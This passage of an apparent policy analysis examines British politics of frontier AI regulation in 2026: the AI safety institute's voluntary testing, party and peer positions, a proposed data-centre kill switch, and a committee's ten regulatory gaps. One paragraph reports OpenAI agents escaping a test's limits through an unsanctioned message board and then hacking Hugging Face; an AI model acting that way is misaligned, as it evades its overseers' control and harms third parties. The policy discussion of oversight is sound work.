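|---|---|---|
| The state tests models | The institute continues, with more money and a more public role in advising the prime minister | Existing practice, with no Act behind it |
| Access is voluntary | Developers still decide before release; the cyber bill might compel some tests of models that essential services use | Proposed |
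| No authority can stop a release | Ministers explored a power to restrict dangerous systems, and Narayan told companies not to release what they cannot control | Only said |
| Abroad, Britain prefers shared evidence to binding bans | Britain seeks agreement on four guardrails, one or two of which could become limits | Only said |

Like Sunak, Burnham has been firmest on state testing. He increased the institute's budget, kept the institute when its department was abolished, and based his most important speech of the autumn on its advice.

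The cyber bill is the most substantial departure. If Parliament passes the AI clause and ministers write strong rules under it, some developers will for the first time have a legal duty to let the British state examine their models. That would weaken the voluntary access arrangement through the law on power stations rather than a law on AI. But a company could still refuse to show the institute a model it had not yet released, and access to unreleased models is the more important half of the arrangement.

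Burnham has used stronger language on control than Starmer ever did. He believes that companies are nearing a dangerous tipping point, and says officials advised him that the decisive choices would fall within the next year or so. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that his government had nevertheless decided to seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home. Four days later Reynolds ruled out compulsory independent testing under British law alone. If ministers keep to that sequence, a British law on frontier AI is unlikely before the G20 presidency ends in late 2027, and would take longer still if the other members cannot agree.

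## Where the parties and Parliament stand

Ministers never introduced a bill on frontier AI, so MPs have never had to vote on one. The best evidence of what the parties think comes from speeches, questions and committee reports. Nearly everyone who mentions the institute in them thinks it is valuable, but far fewer think testing is enough. Several of the institute's admirers want it to have more power or a law to back it up.

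### The Conservatives in opposition

The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, warned in July 2026 that AI firms "won't come here" if Britain overregulates. Koopman (2026), in *Kemi Badenoch*, reports that she also worried about high energy costs and the state of Britain's capital markets. She shares Sunak's presumption in favour of innovation, but he also warned that companies should not mark their own homework. Her remark doesn't rule out a law, since a short testing duty might not count as overregulation. But she emphasises the danger of doing too much, whereas Conservative ministers said in 2024 that every country would eventually have to legislate.

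Viscount Camrose, Sunak's AI minister and now the Conservatives' technology spokesman in the Lords, sounds more worried about the technology itself. He recalled in January 2026 that human-level AI was more of a thought experiment when he took his first university course on the subject in 1999, and said it was now moving "far faster than anyone has expected" (Camrose 2026, *AI Systems*). In another exchange, a peer who was almost certainly Camrose argued that regulation of superintelligence "is going to have to be global", and asked whether ministers were making full use of Britain's power to bring countries together. (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* attributes the question to the minister and the answer to Camrose, but the answer is plainly a minister's.) Sunak took much the same line at Bletchley.

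Lord Colgrain, a Conservative backbencher, gave a fuller defence of Sunak's record in a Lords debate on 8 January 2026 (Hansard, 2026). He praised the institute for checking new technology "without stunting innovation" and wanted ministers to strengthen it. He thought it imprudent to give AI companies completely free rein. He complained that Labour had promised binding rules and then stalled, so companies had to prepare for measures that might never come. He did not say whether Labour should pass the promised law or drop it.

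That position suits an opposition party, which can criticise the delay without choosing between the alternatives. The Conservatives could have applied a more demanding test from their own February 2024 paper, which listed the conditions for binding rules, including a loss of confidence that all the relevant companies would keep their promises. It would be useful to know whether they think the events of September 2026 met those conditions.

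On 30 November the Conservative MP David Reed asked about proposals to let the American government temporarily halt the development of advanced AI on safety grounds. The minister gave no view on such a power in the answer (Reed and Elmore), and Reed's question doesn't commit his party to a position.

The two front benches now give similar reasons for caution. Badenoch fears that regulation would keep AI companies out of Britain, and Labour's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, fears that a British law would keep out the newest models, as Constantin reports. On compulsory testing, Reynolds is closer to Badenoch than to Labour's 2024 manifesto.

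### The Liberal Democrats and the smaller parties

The Liberal Democrats make the clearest case for going beyond testing. Their 2024 manifesto promised a framework for regulating AI across industries. Lord Clement-Jones, their technology spokesman in the Lords, told peers that he had signed the international call for AI red lines (Clement-Jones (2026), in *AI Systems*).

Three weeks later, in Clement-Jones (2026), in *Superintelligent AI*, he regretted that governments had not followed the "Warnock approach", which a Lords committee on AI had recommended eight years earlier. The philosopher Mary Warnock led an inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research that reported in 1984. Parliament later set up an authority to license the work and banned researchers from keeping human embryos alive beyond about 14 days. Britain has therefore combined expert inspection with licences and a red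 line before, in a field where people also disagreed about the benefits and dangers. (Clement-Jones declared that he advises the law firm DLA Piper on AI regulation and policy.)

In its 2024 manifesto, the Green Party called for a precautionary approach to AI, coordinated with Europe, but its politicians do not necessarily share the fear of superintelligence. Baroness Bennett, a former Green leader, began her speech in the January debate from "a position of some scepticism" about human-level AI, and cited experts who doubt that language models can reach it without some kind of body. The institute's letter to Burnham in November makes that scepticism harder to defend.

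Bennett was more concerned about what happens when people depend on AI and the systems it relies on fail. A power cut in Berlin that week had hit 45,000 households, as well as hospitals and care homes. Northumberland's council was trying out a flood prediction service that might use AI, and such a service needs power and reliable data during storms, which can disrupt both. Testing frontier models before release would do little to reduce this risk.

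Neither Reform UK nor the Scottish National Party (SNP) has a member on either of the two parliamentary committees that published reports on AI regulation in autumn 2026, and the SNP does not appoint peers. Their positions on frontier models are therefore unclear from this evidence, and they should not be counted as part of a consensus.

### Peers who want to prohibit superintelligence

Some of the strongest demands for prohibition come from Sunak's party. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, the Conservative who opened the January debate, wanted the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international agreement to prohibit it.

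Lord Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, supported a prohibition until people know how to control such systems. He also raised the problem of enforcement. Advanced AI depends on specialised chips in very large data centres, and the machines that make the chips are scarce. Governments could monitor the machines, the chips and the data centres. He asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power stations do.

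On 29 January a Labour peer, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, asked the government about its plans to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence (Hansard, 2026). Hunt and Fairfax both thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its help, so the two debates are not independent signs of a change of mood in Parliament. But ControlAI still had to find peers in both main parties willing to make the case, and Goldsmith said many of those in the room had already called for a prohibition.

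Crossbench peers, who belong to no party, mostly asked for something more modest. Baroness Cass called the institute a step in the right direction but thought Britain was at significant risk without a legislative framework. Baroness Kidron wanted the institute to have more autonomy and power. Her main worry was reliance on American companies, and she argued that a state has lost its sovereignty if it cannot inspect or leave the systems it depends on. Her example was a £240 million contract that the Ministry of Defence had just awarded to Palantir, an American software firm, though the Mythos 5.1 dispute eight months later illustrated her concern much better.

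Baroness Browning, a Conservative, compared AI with the internet, whose harms she thought Britain had learned to deal with far too late. Westminster Brief records that an MP who had worked at Ofcom made a related point in a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025. The MP said governments had refrained from regulating the internet in order to support innovation, but a few large companies took over most of it, and the public got less variety and safety than it might have wanted.

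This is an objection to Sunak's principle as well as his timing, because if it is right, leaving companies alone does not reliably produce innovation. The comparison is imperfect, since internet companies grew large for many reasons and Britain could not have prevented most of that growth by itself. But it is a fair warning that ministers who wait for the evidence may be unable to regulate an industry that has become very powerful in the meantime.

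### Lord Holmes's bill and public opinion

Lord Holmes, the Conservative peer who rejected "wait and see", has proposed a private member's bill that would create an independent AI regulator. He wants legislation to cover the whole economy, a much wider scope than that of Kyle's bill. Private member's bills, which are introduced by MPs or peers who are not ministers, rarely become law without the government's help.

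In *The upcoming King's Speech*, a Computer Weekly article written about 20 months after Labour's first programme, Holmes complained that the government had produced no bill and no consultation. He added that ministers had indicated they needed new Acts of Parliament for frontier AI, copyright, chatbots and a scheme called the AI Growth Lab. If so, existing law seems unlikely to be enough.

Holmes also rejects the idea that Britain has to choose between regulation and innovation. His example is the regulatory sandbox for financial technology, which nearly a hundred jurisdictions have copied. The sandbox is good evidence that a regulator can help new companies, but weaker evidence that AI developers would welcome compulsory testing, because companies apply to join a sandbox and get something they want from it.

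Holmes cites an Ada Lovelace Institute poll in which 89% of respondents supported an independent regulator, but he does not give its date, sample size or question wording, so the figure is only a rough guide to public opinion. People will often support a regulator when a pollster doesn't mention any drawbacks, and the answer might change if the question said that British users could have to wait longer for new models. Still, a majority would probably support a regulator even if the question were better worded, so ministers who resist one are probably not responding to public demand.

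The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, calls the law on AI "patchy and confused" and finds that no single body coordinates regulation. The committee was also concerned that powerful developers can pass legal liability to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems, even though these users are often less able to spot or prevent dangers. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the committee wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the entire AI supply chain.

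The committee has six Labour members, three Conservatives, two Liberal Democrats and a crossbencher. It credited the government with important steps on national security, but most of its examples concerned other problems, such as systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, or that flag workers for disciplinary action without good reason. The institute has not focused on bias since February 2025, so its tests are not much help here. The committee's findings support regulating ordinary uses of AI but don't settle whether frontier developers should have to submit their models for testing.

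### Emergency powers and the September questions

By early September 2026 Clement-Jones had proposed an emergency shutdown power, or "kill switch", as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that he also wanted the government to be able to shut down data centres when national security was at risk. He described the powers as a "vital safety net" that could stop a runaway system before it compromised critical infrastructure. In October the government tabled its own amendment, which is mainly about inspecting and testing AI in essential services.

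If an AI agent running in a British data centre began to attack the electricity grid, officials with Clement-Jones's powers could order the operator to switch it off. If the agent were running in Virginia, they could perhaps tell British companies to disconnect from it, but would need American help to stop it. They would also have to notice the attack in time, and cutting power to a whole data centre could interrupt any hospital or bank that relies on it.

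These are reasons to draft the power carefully and practise using it, but not very good reasons to go without it, since an imperfect switch is better than relying on the operator to cooperate voluntarily. The proposal would also leave the institute's work unchanged. A government can support testing before release and still want a way to act when the tests have missed something.

In the same week, Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, asked ministers about a real incident. In July, several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In her letter to Kanishka Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah asked whether companies had to report such incidents and whether ministers thought the rules were adequate.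 She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or the government was considering additional statutory requirements.

The two options she gave Narayan were a fair summary of what the government had been avoiding for two years, though she did not endorse a particular law in the letter.

### The business committee's ten gaps

Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went much further. It also questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns at its October hearing. According to the committee, Byrne said afterwards that Parliament could not allow companies "freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control".

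The committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. Its members called the institute's work "invaluable" and wanted to protect the voluntary cooperation behind it. They identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety and made recommendations for each.

| Gap | What filling it would add to the present system |
|---|---|
| 1. No definition of acceptable harm and risk | A standard for judging test results |
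| 2. No statutory power to get access to models | A right of entry for testers |
| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | Outside checks on what companies report |
| 4. Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Rules that apply before a model is ready for release |
| 5. No requirement for evidence of safety before release | A duty on the developer to make the case |
| 6. No mandatory incident reporting | Information about failures that tests missed |
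| 7. No power to restrict or halt deployment | A way to act on an alarming result |
| 8. Weak safeguards for irreversible release | More caution before a company publishes a model's weights |
| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | Compensation for people whom AI harms |
| 10. Weak protection for whistleblowers | Warnings from staff who see what testers cannot |

The second and seventh gaps matter most for the evaluation-first stance, because if they were filled, access would no longer be voluntary and developers would no longer have sole control over releases. The committee wrote that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide what risk is acceptable.

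Filling the fifth gap would be a bigger change than it seems, because developers would have to show that a model was safe enough, and a lack of evidence would count against release. Nobody yet knows how to certify a frontier model as safe, so Parliament would have to fill the first gap, the lack of a definition of acceptable risk, before the fifth. Without that definition, a strict demand for proof could amount to a ban on every frontier model, and a loose one could be met by filling in a form.

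The committee thought no single law would be enough. It described five approaches that might have to work together: specific rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It has also asked for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure the convention. Ministers currently plan to seek international agreement first, while the committee wanted domestic measures in the short and medium term.

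Its economic argument is the reverse of Badenoch's. The members cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual labour productivity growth, which they calculated could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. They argued that Britain would get the full benefit only if people trusted AI, and that recent incidents had damaged that trust. The OECD's figures don't measure how regulation would affect trust, so they can't show that a safety law would pay for itself. But the argument is plausible for hospitals and banks, which have a lot to lose from a system that behaves unpredictably.

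Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour, two are Conservatives and two are Liberal Democrats. Select committees usually seek agreement but can adopt a report by majority vote, so publication alone does not prove that both Conservatives supported every recommendation. The report is better evidence of a division within Labour, because a committee with a Labour chair and majority wanted powers that a Labour government had promised in part and then not delivered.

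When Burnham announced his four guardrails twelve days later, Byrne told him that they echoed many of the report's principles, according to the transcript Byrne published. The guardrails and the report overlap on incident reporting and independent verification, but Burnham did not adopt the committee's more difficult ideas of a statutory right of access to models and a power to halt their release.

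### What Anthropic has asked for

Ministers had worried since 2024 that a law would deter AI developers, but at least one developer now wants some legislation. In her letter to Byrne on 4 December, White wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier". That week he had published five principles for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement that would keep humans involved in AI development.

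Some evidence supports his concern. The outside evaluator METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI for research and development. Anthropic broadly agreed.

A speed limit would restrict how companies build models, which neither Kyle's narrow bill nor Burnham's guardrails clearly did. But White did not ask Parliament to pass one, and Anthropic may prefer an American law or an international agreement, which would bind more of its competitors. White said the company had begun taking voluntary steps towards Amodei's principles.

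Amodei's position weakens the claim that any binding rule would drive frontier companies away, at least in Anthropic's case, but it doesn't mean that MPs should let the company design the rule. Onwurah also objected in her September letter that Matt Clifford, who wrote Labour's AI action plan, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether any conflict would be serious enough for the government to require a change of role.
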